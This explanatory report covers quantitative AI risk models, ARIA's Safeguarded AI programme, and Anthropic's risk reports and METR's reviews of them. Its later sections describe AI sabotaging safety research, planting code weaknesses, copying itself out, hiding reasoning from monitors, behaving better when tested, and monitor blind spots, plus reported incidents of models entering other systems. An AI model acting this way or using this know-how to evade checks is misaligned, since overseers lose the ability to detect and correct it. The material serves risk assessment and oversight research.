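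There is much less evidence for frontier AI. Carlucci and colleagues ran STPA alongside two other methods that examine the whole system, and each found different kinds of problem. But neither AI study compared STPA with an older method such as fault tree analysis, and neither used a company's internal records. Mylius proposes a trial that would begin to fill this gap. One or two people at an AI company would analyse a single threat, compare their results with the hazards the company already knew about, and record how long the work took. Finding serious hazards that the company had missed would be a reason to extend the analysis, but finding none would not rule them out, because both methods could have missed the same ones.

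## Models that turn test scores and proofs into risk estimates

A company can use hazard analysis to identify which events to prevent, but not to estimate how likely they are. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies have little guidance on estimating that likelihood from tests of an AI model's abilities. The tests may also understate those abilities, because testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will.

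Since 2025, several research groups have tried to fill this gap by asking experts what a test score implies for each stage of an attack and combining the answers in a statistical model. A British government programme had the more ambitious aim of proving mathematically that the probability of harm stays below a limit the public has helped to choose.

### From a test score to an expected loss

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed models so far. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, follow six steps. They choose a scenario, divide it into parts, estimate the risk without AI, select tests that indicate how much an AI could help, ask experts how each test result would change each part, and combine the answers by simulation. The basic formula is:

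Expected annual loss = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. An attacker has to complete every stage, so P is the product of the stage probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … Each stage probability applies to an attacker who has completed the previous stage and has an AI with a given test result. Completing the previous stage is included as a condition because attackers who get through a difficult early stage are probably more skilled than average.

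The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe any real attack.

| | Without AI | With an AI that passes a certain test |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 2.5 |
| Probability of completing stage 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Probability of completing stage 2 | 25% | 40% |
| Probability of completing stage 3 | 40% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million |
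| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $36 million |

Without AI, 5% of 200 attempts a year succeed, giving ten successes. With AI, 12% of 300 succeed, giving 36. No single figure rises by more than 60%, but the expected loss more than triples. A company that considered each ability separately could easily miss this increase.

Experts are rarely sure of such figures, so they also give a range for each. A computer then picks a random value from each range, multiplies them together, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

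A simplified example shows why the distribution matters. Suppose the probability of completing stage 2 with AI is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, and the damage is equally likely to be $200,000 or $1.8 million. The averages are the same as in the table. If the two are independent, the annual loss is equally likely to be $3.6 million, $10.8 million, $32.4 million or $97.2 million. The average loss is still $36 million, but there is a one-in-four chance of losing more than $50 million.

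If the two values are always both high or both low, the average rises to $50.4 million, and the chance of losing more than $50 million doubles to one in two. Murray and colleagues partly account for this dependence by taking all the values in each simulated year from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one part can be pessimistic about the rest. However, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. An AI that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. Estimating the relationship between every pair of quantities is impractical, because even ten quantities form 45 pairs.

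### What experts inferred from the scores

SaferAI had first tried the method on a single stage. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create and deploy working malware after gaining access to a large company's systems. The researchers told the experts that the probability without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

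The experts then looked at five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these five. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest that the criminals' AI could solve, wrote down an estimate of the probability of success, discussed it for five minutes and revised it. Their estimates were 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

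These ranges come from very few people. The researchers invited twenty experts, seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the task. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

The experts worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same scores. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that solved hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles do not capture, and that few criminals know how to use an AI well. More puzzles of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a realistic task with and without AI.

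For the nine later models, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts and recruited nine, who worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. Each estimate included a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and a level of confidence. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range, but some experts did this much more consistently than others.

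For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's. Jackson and colleagues note that using an AI is also circular, because the system producing the estimate resembles the one being assessed.

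In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by the most capable attackers. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead these attackers or get in their way. But they also expressed their uncertainty in narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages and accounts for part of the apparent fall in risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

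### Adding the safeguards

Both SaferAI studies assumed that attackers had full use of the AI's abilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by using a model that anyone could download and modify. The estimates therefore describe an AI without effective safeguards. A company that has tested its classifier would still have to add that evidence to the estimates.

In the invented example, the expected loss was $10 million without AI and $36 million with it. If the company's safeguards kept nine in ten attackers from using the AI, the expected loss would be roughly 0.9 × $10 million + 0.1 × $36 million, or $12.6 million. But a classifier that misses 5% of dangerous requests stops fewer than 95% of attackers, because they can try again. If each request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 requests has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The expected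 loss would then be about $27 million. To estimate the loss from the miss rate, the company needs to know how many attempts people can make before its staff or software cut them off, which it cannot learn from testing the classifier alone.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) links key risk indicators to key control indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a model's score on a test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards reduce that risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which draws on this work, companies should use both indicators to apply a stated tolerance for the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company could decide that once a model can solve puzzles of a certain difficulty, no more than a set share of attackers may get past its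 safeguards.

This resembles the constraint in Carlucci and colleagues' hazard analysis that safeguards must match a model's capabilities, but it is expressed in numbers. Campos and colleagues propose that the company record both indicators in a risk register, with the risk owner's name and the level of risk before and after the safeguards. The link between the indicators still needs justification. Without a model of how the harm would occur, the company cannot know whether the required level of protection is strict enough for that score.

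A company may not have the data for such a model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used in nuclear power and aerospace. The adapted version sorts risks into bands and does not require precise probabilities. Assessors use a workbook to examine the system's abilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system's abilities and backwards from possible harms, and record their assumptions. This structured search is less likely to miss a hazard than an assessment of a few well-known scenarios. Bands also suit sparse data, though a wide band may not show whether the risk is above or below the company's limit.

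### Newer models and the problem of checking them

SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes larger networks that cover the wider situation, including defences. These are meant to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a limit at which a company would have to pause deployment or commission an audit. Analysts can update the estimate when new evidence arrives.

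These networks have practical limits. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, can require 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders responding to a new attack and attackers then changing their methods.

Jackson and colleagues discussed these problems with 22 experts at a workshop. They concluded that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small selection of scenarios and leave out whatever nobody has modelled. The tests used in risk models also become less useful as AI improves. Cybench scores rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than half for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Once an AI model solves every puzzle, later models can't score higher, even if they are much more dangerous.

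Checking the estimates is even harder, because the catastrophes these AI risk models describe have not happened, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods. The workshop suggested checking parts of a model separately, for example by comparing an expert's estimate for one stage with the result of an uplift study. It also suggested keeping a list of every assumption with the evidence for it, and updating the estimate at fixed intervals and whenever an assumption fails or a much more capable AI appears.

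Researchers can also create small failures in a controlled setting and see whether a score predicts them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) takes this approach to loss of control, a risk on which expert opinion varies greatly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The researchers tested 13 AI models on five scenarios in each area of risk, with 20 variations of each scenario, and compared each model's failure rate with the score they had given it. A close match would be evidence that the score predicts behaviour in those scenarios. Whether it also predicts behaviour elsewhere would depend on how realistic the scenarios are.

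### Proofs measured against a public limit

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to replace expert estimates with proofs through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, argues that tests are good at revealing problems but give little assurance when they find none. Users may phrase their requests differently from the testers or build the model into a larger piece of software that nobody tested.

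Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold for every starting condition in a defined set, even an infinite one. The programme's proposed "gatekeeper" would work in several steps:

1. AI systems and human specialists build a mathematical model of the surroundings, such as an electricity grid, and state what counts as harm there.
2. Developers train an AI controller for that setting in a form that is easier to verify.
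3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller keeps the probability of harm below the limit.
4. A separate program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

The proof would cover events in the grid as well as the controller's outputs, so it would link component evidence directly to system-level risk, and nobody would have to guess that risk from a test score.

However, the proof holds only if the mathematical model of the surroundings is accurate. Suppose the proof shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. If the model does, the proof guarantees nothing, so the upper limit on the overall probability of harm is 0.000001 + 0.01, or about 1%. Improving the proof would barely change this figure, whereas checking the model could. Dalrymple recognised the problem and wanted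 teams of people to audit these models, so the models had to be understandable to humans.

In aviation, the regulator sets the limit on acceptable risk, but AI companies mostly set their own. The call for proposals for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million for social scientists, lawyers and others to work on questions such as how the public could deliberate about acceptable risk.

One tool it proposed adapting was the societal risk curve, which regulators use in fields such as nuclear energy. The curve shows how often accidents that kill at least a given number of people are allowed to happen. For example, a society might accept accidents that kill at least ten people once in 1,000 years, but accidents that kill at least 1,000 only once in a million years. Average deaths per year can't express this preference, because one death every year and 1,000 deaths once in 1,000 years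 have the same average. A company could compare the curve with the distribution from a risk model if the model measured harm in deaths, but SaferAI's models measure it in dollars.

ARIA also wanted to fund research on governing organisations that develop such AI. It asked how to make them give enough weight to risks to the public when deciding on releases, publications and dangerous experiments, and it wanted decision-making rules they could write into their bylaws. It chose six teams, according to its *Safeguarded AI* list of funded teams. One works on governance models for organisations that develop advanced AI, another on combining people's different safety preferences, and a third on public deliberation about what AI systems should do.

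### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA had planned to give a single organisation £18 million to do the machine-learning work, and its call for proposals (ARIA, 2025) set a deadline of 1 October. By late November, ARIA had abandoned the selection. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the abilities that the specialist team was supposed to develop.

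ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its work on uses such as power grids and supply chains, and concentrated on cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, that plan relied partly on the possibility that AI with dangerous uses would not become openly available, and recent progress had ruled that out.

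Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple as programme director and set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the founding document, Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

| | Plan in 2024 | Plan by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Fund one organisation to develop AI that can model the world and prove safety | Cancelled, with the £18 million moved to tools |
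| Tools | Build a language for world models and a proof checker | Build a broader toolkit that many AI agents can use at once |
| Applications | Control physical systems such as power grids | Start with cybersecurity |
| Governance | Study public risk limits and the developing organisation | Continue the work on public preferences, accountability and trust |
| Route to lower risk | Deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Make society more resilient |

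ARIA still intends to prove properties of important systems. Such proofs can be valuable. In earlier work by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the programme no longer aims to show within its lifetime that a frontier AI company could put its general-purpose models behind a gatekeeper. The cancellation also left the governance researchers without the organisation that was supposed to adopt their rules first, though other AI developers could still use them.

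Ammann expects AI to do more of the work of finding proofs, leaving people to check the definitions of safety and the assumptions behind them. An organisation that receives a proof from someone else also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system the organisation is about to use. RobotCorp had this problem with Google DeepMind's safety case, and a computer-checked proof would not solve it.

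### When an uncertain number is useful

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare very different risks. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify at all. SaferAI's results support the warning, since a few experts' views about puzzles, or an AI's tendency to give narrow ranges, can noticeably change an estimate of annual losses.

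The SaferAI researchers reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which a label such as "moderate risk" does not. Their pilot supports this, because the two groups' estimates differed mainly over how closely puzzles resemble real attacks, a question researchers can investigate. A company that releases a model without an estimate has still accepted some level of risk, and its reasons may contain the same weak assumptions in a form nobody can check.

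This is a good reason to write the estimate down, but a weaker one for basing a release decision on it. Jackson and colleagues point out that different uses need different evidence. Two risk models might give very different expected losses but both show that one safeguard would reduce the loss more than another. A company choosing between the safeguards needs only that ranking. To show that a risk is below a limit, the company needs an upper bound, which a model covering a few selected scenarios cannot provide. It can add a safety margin, but the right size for that margin depends largely on scenarios nobody has modelled. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin, though Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' thresholds often lack one.

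AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to prefer low estimates. Some workshop participants therefore wanted developers to produce at least a basic risk model, and wanted independent evaluators to challenge it using their own information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation that has provided services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

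## Anthropic's company-wide risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published its own judgements of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, has reviewed several of these judgements. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divides the risk from misaligned models (roughly, those that work against what their developers intend) into factors, and supports most of them with evidence from alignment tests, capability tests or monitoring. Readers can therefore see where each piece of component evidence enters the system-level judgement. However, Anthropic rates the factors in words such as "low", not in numbers as SaferAI's researchers did, so readers cannot simply multiply them.

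### From one model to the whole company

Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for a duty that its safety policy might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models in use that summer, chiefly Claude Opus 4. The report relied on three general claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that were consistent across conversations.

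An internal stress-testing team and METR reviewed the pilot. Anthropic let them read the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. METR (2025) also interviewed key employees and agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement concerned "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which Anthropic's tests might not reveal.

In February 2026 Anthropic prepared a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a separate report on catastrophic risk from its AI systems in general. The ratings have since risen.

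| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Its rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025, chiefly Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | The company's AI systems | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | The company's AI systems, chiefly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 | Low |

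In the April update, Anthropic added that it would have to make faster progress on mitigations if it was to keep risks low.

Anthropic revised some of these reports during METR's reviews. METR's March 2026 review covers two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and METR expected the public version to be revised to resemble the later one. METR's May 2026 review, on a different section of the February company-wide report, also has an original and an updated version. Readers who rely on METR's opinion therefore need to check which text it applies to.

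### Eight pathways to a catastrophe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. It addresses three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment argument is the most formal. It concerns a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses that access to tamper with systems or decisions, which makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, which fall into four pairs.

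| Target | What the model might do |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Hold back effort across many projects, or undermine particular ones |
| Future models | Plant hidden weaknesses in code to help a later misaligned model, or corrupt the data used to train one |
| Anthropic's control of the model | Copy itself out of the company and operate independently, or keep running inside the company without authorisation |
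| Other organisations | Undermine research at other large AI developers, or undermine decisions in major governments |

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Under this definition, a single computation by a model in a given context is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. The computation must also be able to influence the model's output, but it need not be observable.

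This definition leaves out honest mistakes and careless code. Mowshowitz considers the resulting threat model too narrow, and points to recent failures at OpenAI that led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz thinks most of the harm was incidental to what the AI was trying to do, and that it included damage to OpenAI's own training process. Leveson and Thomas's hazard analysis would not make this distinction, because it covers unsafe actions whatever the motive.

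### How Anthropic divides the risk

Anthropic defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nobody has prevented. In words, its breakdown is:

Total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + deliberately engineered risk

Covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Each part of covered risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

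Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but causes harm through some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI has put into the model on purpose.

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is pervasive if it affects a broad range of inputs, so that it would probably appear during training or testing, and context-dependent if it arises only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For both unknown kinds, Anthropic counts only severe misalignment, which could contribute to one of the eight pathways.

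Anthropic makes eight numbered claims. Claims 2 to 6 support the ratings of the factors in covered risk.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low when combined with the expected harm (Claim 4) | See probability | Low (Claim 5) |

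Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are sufficient, which keeps uncovered risk low. Claim 8 is that engineered risk is low. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, supports several of the others, so it has no cell of its own.

Mowshowitz calls the equations accounting identities. They are true by definition and would be equally true of a very dangerous model, but they show which evidence matters for which kind of misalignment. Anthropic already knows that its models sometimes misbehave, so for known misalignment it has to show that the harm is small or that its staff and safeguards would limit it. For unknown pervasive misalignment, it relies mainly on the probability being very low.

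The component evidence enters the calculation at different points, and each piece needs a further assumption before it says anything about risk.

| Evidence | Factor it supports | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether the model behaves as intended | Probability of unknown pervasive misalignment | The model behaves the same way when people use it |
| Experience with earlier models and with models deliberately trained to misbehave | The same probability | The new models resemble them |
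| Misbehaviour that Anthropic has already seen | Expected harm from known misalignment | Anthropic has seen the worst of it |
| Evidence that the model would struggle to carry out a long plan without error | Expected harm from context-dependent misalignment | The model has not improved since |
| Tests of whether the model can reason or act unnoticed | Any factor that relies on people noticing misbehaviour | The model has not hidden this ability |
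| Monitoring and limits on access | Share of harm left unmitigated | They cover the relevant activity, and staff respond in time |

Claim 7 resembles the step in aviation where engineers list an aircraft's failure conditions. The engineers start from a known set of functions, but Anthropic had to imagine what a misaligned model might try. Mowshowitz accepts the eight pathways as plausible examples, but does not think that dealing with them shows the company could deal with others. Anthropic chose the eight and then prepared its answers to them, so a better test would be how well its safeguards handled a pathway that nobody had considered when designing them.

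### When an alignment test finds nothing

Anthropic gives four reasons for rating unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely. It has not seen such misalignment in earlier models trained in similar ways. It has deliberately trained models to misbehave, and their misbehaviour was easy to see. It considers a model highly unlikely to misbehave in use without having shown similar behaviour in training. Finally, it found no sign of the problem in its alignment assessment, a collection of tests and reviews of the model's behaviour.

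How much the assessment adds depends on how often it would detect a misaligned model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a new model is pervasively misaligned, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment detects 90% of misaligned models, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If it detects half of them, the chance falls to about 2.6%, and if it detects a fifth, to about 4%.

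Nobody has a set of naturally misaligned frontier models to measure that detection rate on. Models deliberately trained to misbehave are the best substitute, but they may be easier to detect. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has questioned how reliably the assessment of Mythos Preview would have detected a coherently misaligned model. Redwood did not consider the assessment critical yet, because models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case.

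A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its assessment, but acknowledges as a limitation of this argument that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Mowshowitz replies that the problem would be worst in the case that matters, because a dangerously misaligned model has the most reason to behave well when tested.

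Developers can also weaken the assessment without meaning to. If they know what it measures and keep adjusting the training until the results look good, the model may learn to do well on the assessment without becoming better aligned. Anthropic asked Claude to review the risk assessment and published Claude's review, which also raised this concern. A favourable review would have been weak evidence, since the assessment was about Claude models, but people can check a specific criticism for themselves.

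### The claim that several others depend on

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate it and limit the harm it can do. A model with strong covert capabilities could plan without leaving signs of it in its written reasoning, disguise its actions, or misbehave only on carefully chosen occasions. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models do these things badly.

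If that is right, the absence of visible misbehaviour is good evidence. The alignment assessment would probably have found serious misalignment, monitoring would probably catch attempts to cause harm, and earlier models' good records would be informative. If it is wrong, all three sources of evidence become less reliable at once, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail.

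This is a common-cause failure within the argument, and it affects the arithmetic in the same way as the shared weakness in the two safeguards did. The following numbers are invented.

| | If Claim 1 is true (95% likely) | If Claim 1 is false (5% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of unknown pervasive misalignment | 1% | 10% |
| Share of harm left unmitigated | 20% | 90% |
| Product of the two | 0.2% | 9% |

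Weighting the two products by how likely each case is gives 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 9%, or 0.64%. The unlikely case contributes about 70% of that total. Averaging each factor separately gives 1.45% and 23.5%, whose product is only 0.34%. The true figure is nearly twice as high because both factors are large in the unlikely case.

A company in this position would reduce its uncertainty more by testing Claim 1 harder than by refining the other factors. But Claim 1 is difficult to test, because a model that was good at concealing things might also conceal how good it was. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, despite doubts about the evidence, and expects it to become less true as models improve.

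### Catching one attempt among many

For most harm that people could still reverse, Anthropic's case for mitigation has four steps. A model trying to cause such harm inside the company would probably have to try many times, and many of those attempts would fall within monitored activity. Monitoring would probably detect at least one, and staff would probably act before the harm became catastrophic.

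The number of attempts matters because even monitoring that checks few actions can catch a model that repeatedly attempts bad ones. Let c be the coverage, here the share of actions that anyone checks, and d the share of checked bad actions that the checker recognises. The chance of catching at least one of n attempts is 1 − (1 − c × d)ⁿ. Suppose the company checks 1% of actions and recognises 80% of the bad ones it checks. Each attempt then has only a 0.8% chance of being caught, but the chance of catching at least one grows quickly with the number of attempts.

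| Number of attempts | 1% checked, 80% of checked bad actions recognised | The same, with a one-in-five chance that every attempt falls where nobody checks | 1% checked, 5% of checked bad actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 55% | 44% | 5% |
| 500 | 98% | 79% | 22% |

The 98% in the first column of results depends on the misses being independent. In the next column, the chance of detection cannot exceed 80%, however often the model tries, because in one case out of five all the attempts fall in the same blind spot. The last column shows what might happen if the model could disguise its actions. The company would check as many actions as before, but after 500 attempts it would probably still have caught nothing. The detection argument therefore also depends on Claim 1.

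Anthropic's monitoring has had blind spots in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a long gap in the coverage of Anthropic's misuse classifiers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched past transcripts and then identified cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during tests.

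Detection may also come too late. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 0.8% chance of being caught, and that a caught attempt does no harm. If the model keeps trying, it is more likely than not to succeed before anyone catches it. That may be tolerable if staff can undo the damage, as they might with a hidden weakness in code. It would be much more serious if the model had copied itself outside the company. Anthropic therefore argues separately about irreversible harm, and claims it would probably detect and limit this too.

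Mowshowitz finds that part of the case unconvincing and wants better evidence that Anthropic could stop a future model from copying itself out of the company's systems. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour, so staff would treat a dangerous attempt as a warning only if it looked different from the usual kind. In the formula, d would have to measure how often people recognise a bad action as dangerous, which may be well below how often a monitor flags it.

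### How training can spoil a monitor's evidence

Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, because a model that plans to cheat may write down the plan. Training can make this evidence less reliable. If developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally apply the penalty to its written reasoning as well, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

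In an invented example, the model might take shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks before the penalty and mention 30 of them in its reasoning. After the penalty, it might take 35 and mention 10. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would see a fall of two thirds, although the total would have fallen only from 40 to 35 and unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 10 to 25.

In that case, changing one component, the model, would spoil the evidence that another, the monitor, relies on, even if the monitor's software stayed the same. A company therefore needs to measure its monitor's detection rate again after changing how it trains the model.

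Such an accident could distort several factors in Anthropic's formula. Known misalignment would seem rarer, the alignment assessment would find less of it, and monitoring would catch a smaller share of attempts. Anthropic's models may have been under similar pressure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic discloses in the August report that it graded its models' written reasoning "quite a lot" during training.

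Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google also finds that monitoring written reasoning is one of its most effective techniques. Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often evade this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so somewhat reduces its performance on hard tasks. Mowshowitz thinks the kind of training restraint Google describes has so far prevented serious damage to monitoring, but that monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons, including models' growing ability to solve problems without writing down their reasoning.

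### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic thought the evidence in August could still plausibly support a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain of the argument. The change therefore reflected how much Anthropic trusted the argument, as well as its assessment of the models.

The Hugging Face incident had made Anthropic less confident in what it had inferred from its deliberately misaligned models. Anthropic had also not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. Those transcripts could affect the claim that known misalignment causes little harm.

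Allowing for a faulty argument is sound practice, especially when claims that all seem convincing share an uncertain assumption.

The higher rating also follows from Anthropic's own breakdown. Total risk is a sum of harms, so it cannot be smaller than any of its parts. Claim 8 rates deliberately engineered risk as low, so, as Mowshowitz points out, the total could not be very low even if covered risk were. This assumes that "low" means the same thing throughout. The inconsistency would have been obvious in numbers, but a company that rates risk in words can rate the total lower than one of its parts without anyone noticing.

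Rating risk in words also makes the change from February hard to interpret. The new rating could reflect a small increase in risk that crossed the boundary between two categories, or a large one. Readers also cannot tell how much of the increase came from more capable models and how much from Anthropic's doubts about its evidence. This matters because better tests might remove the doubts, but a real increase in danger calls for stronger safeguards or tighter limits on use.

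### METR agreed with the rating for different reasons

METR published its review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training.

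The two accounts overlap, since Claim 1 is about a capability that the models seem to lack. But Anthropic also relies on evidence that the models are mostly well aligned and that monitoring would limit the damage if they were not. METR found this part much weaker. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would show if the risk were higher.

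This last criticism applies to Anthropic's method as well as the rating. If Anthropic would have reached much the same conclusion about a more dangerous model, its conclusion is weak evidence of how dangerous this one is. METR's agreement with the conclusion does not validate the method, because METR reached its view largely on other grounds.

The reason for a low risk rating also affects how long the rating holds. A rating that depends on limited ability stops holding as models improve, whereas good safeguards might keep the risk low for a somewhat stronger model. In the pilot, Anthropic's first general claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks. None of the eight main claims in August is about general ability, but Anthropic still supports Claim 4 by arguing that a model would have to get too many steps right to cause a catastrophe.

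New models also arrive faster than the reviews. Anthropic's assessment covered models as they stood on 15 July, and METR's review appeared 97 days later. Anthropic had released another model, Claude Opus 5, after the coverage date. A conclusion that depends on what models cannot do needs to be rechecked for each new model, and an annual or even half-yearly report would come too late to inform the decision to release that model.

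Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could look for gaps in the reasoning, but could not test the monitoring or compare the company's account with its records. METR did at least read the report, whereas QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod's safety case without reading it, but both depended on what the organisation under review chose to tell them.

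The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies have good reasons to withhold details that would help someone evade their safeguards, but here an outside reader would have viewed a factor in the formula too favourably. METR could correct that impression in general terms without publishing the details.

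Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made minor edits in response to its comments but did not change the review's conclusions. The publication of such a critical review suggests Anthropic did not use its veto to protect its image. But a veto would still make it hard to know whether a company had blocked other reviews.

### A threshold that may already have been crossed

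METR had much more information for its next review, which concerned the risk of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data from Anthropic. This time Anthropic could remove only non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed information.

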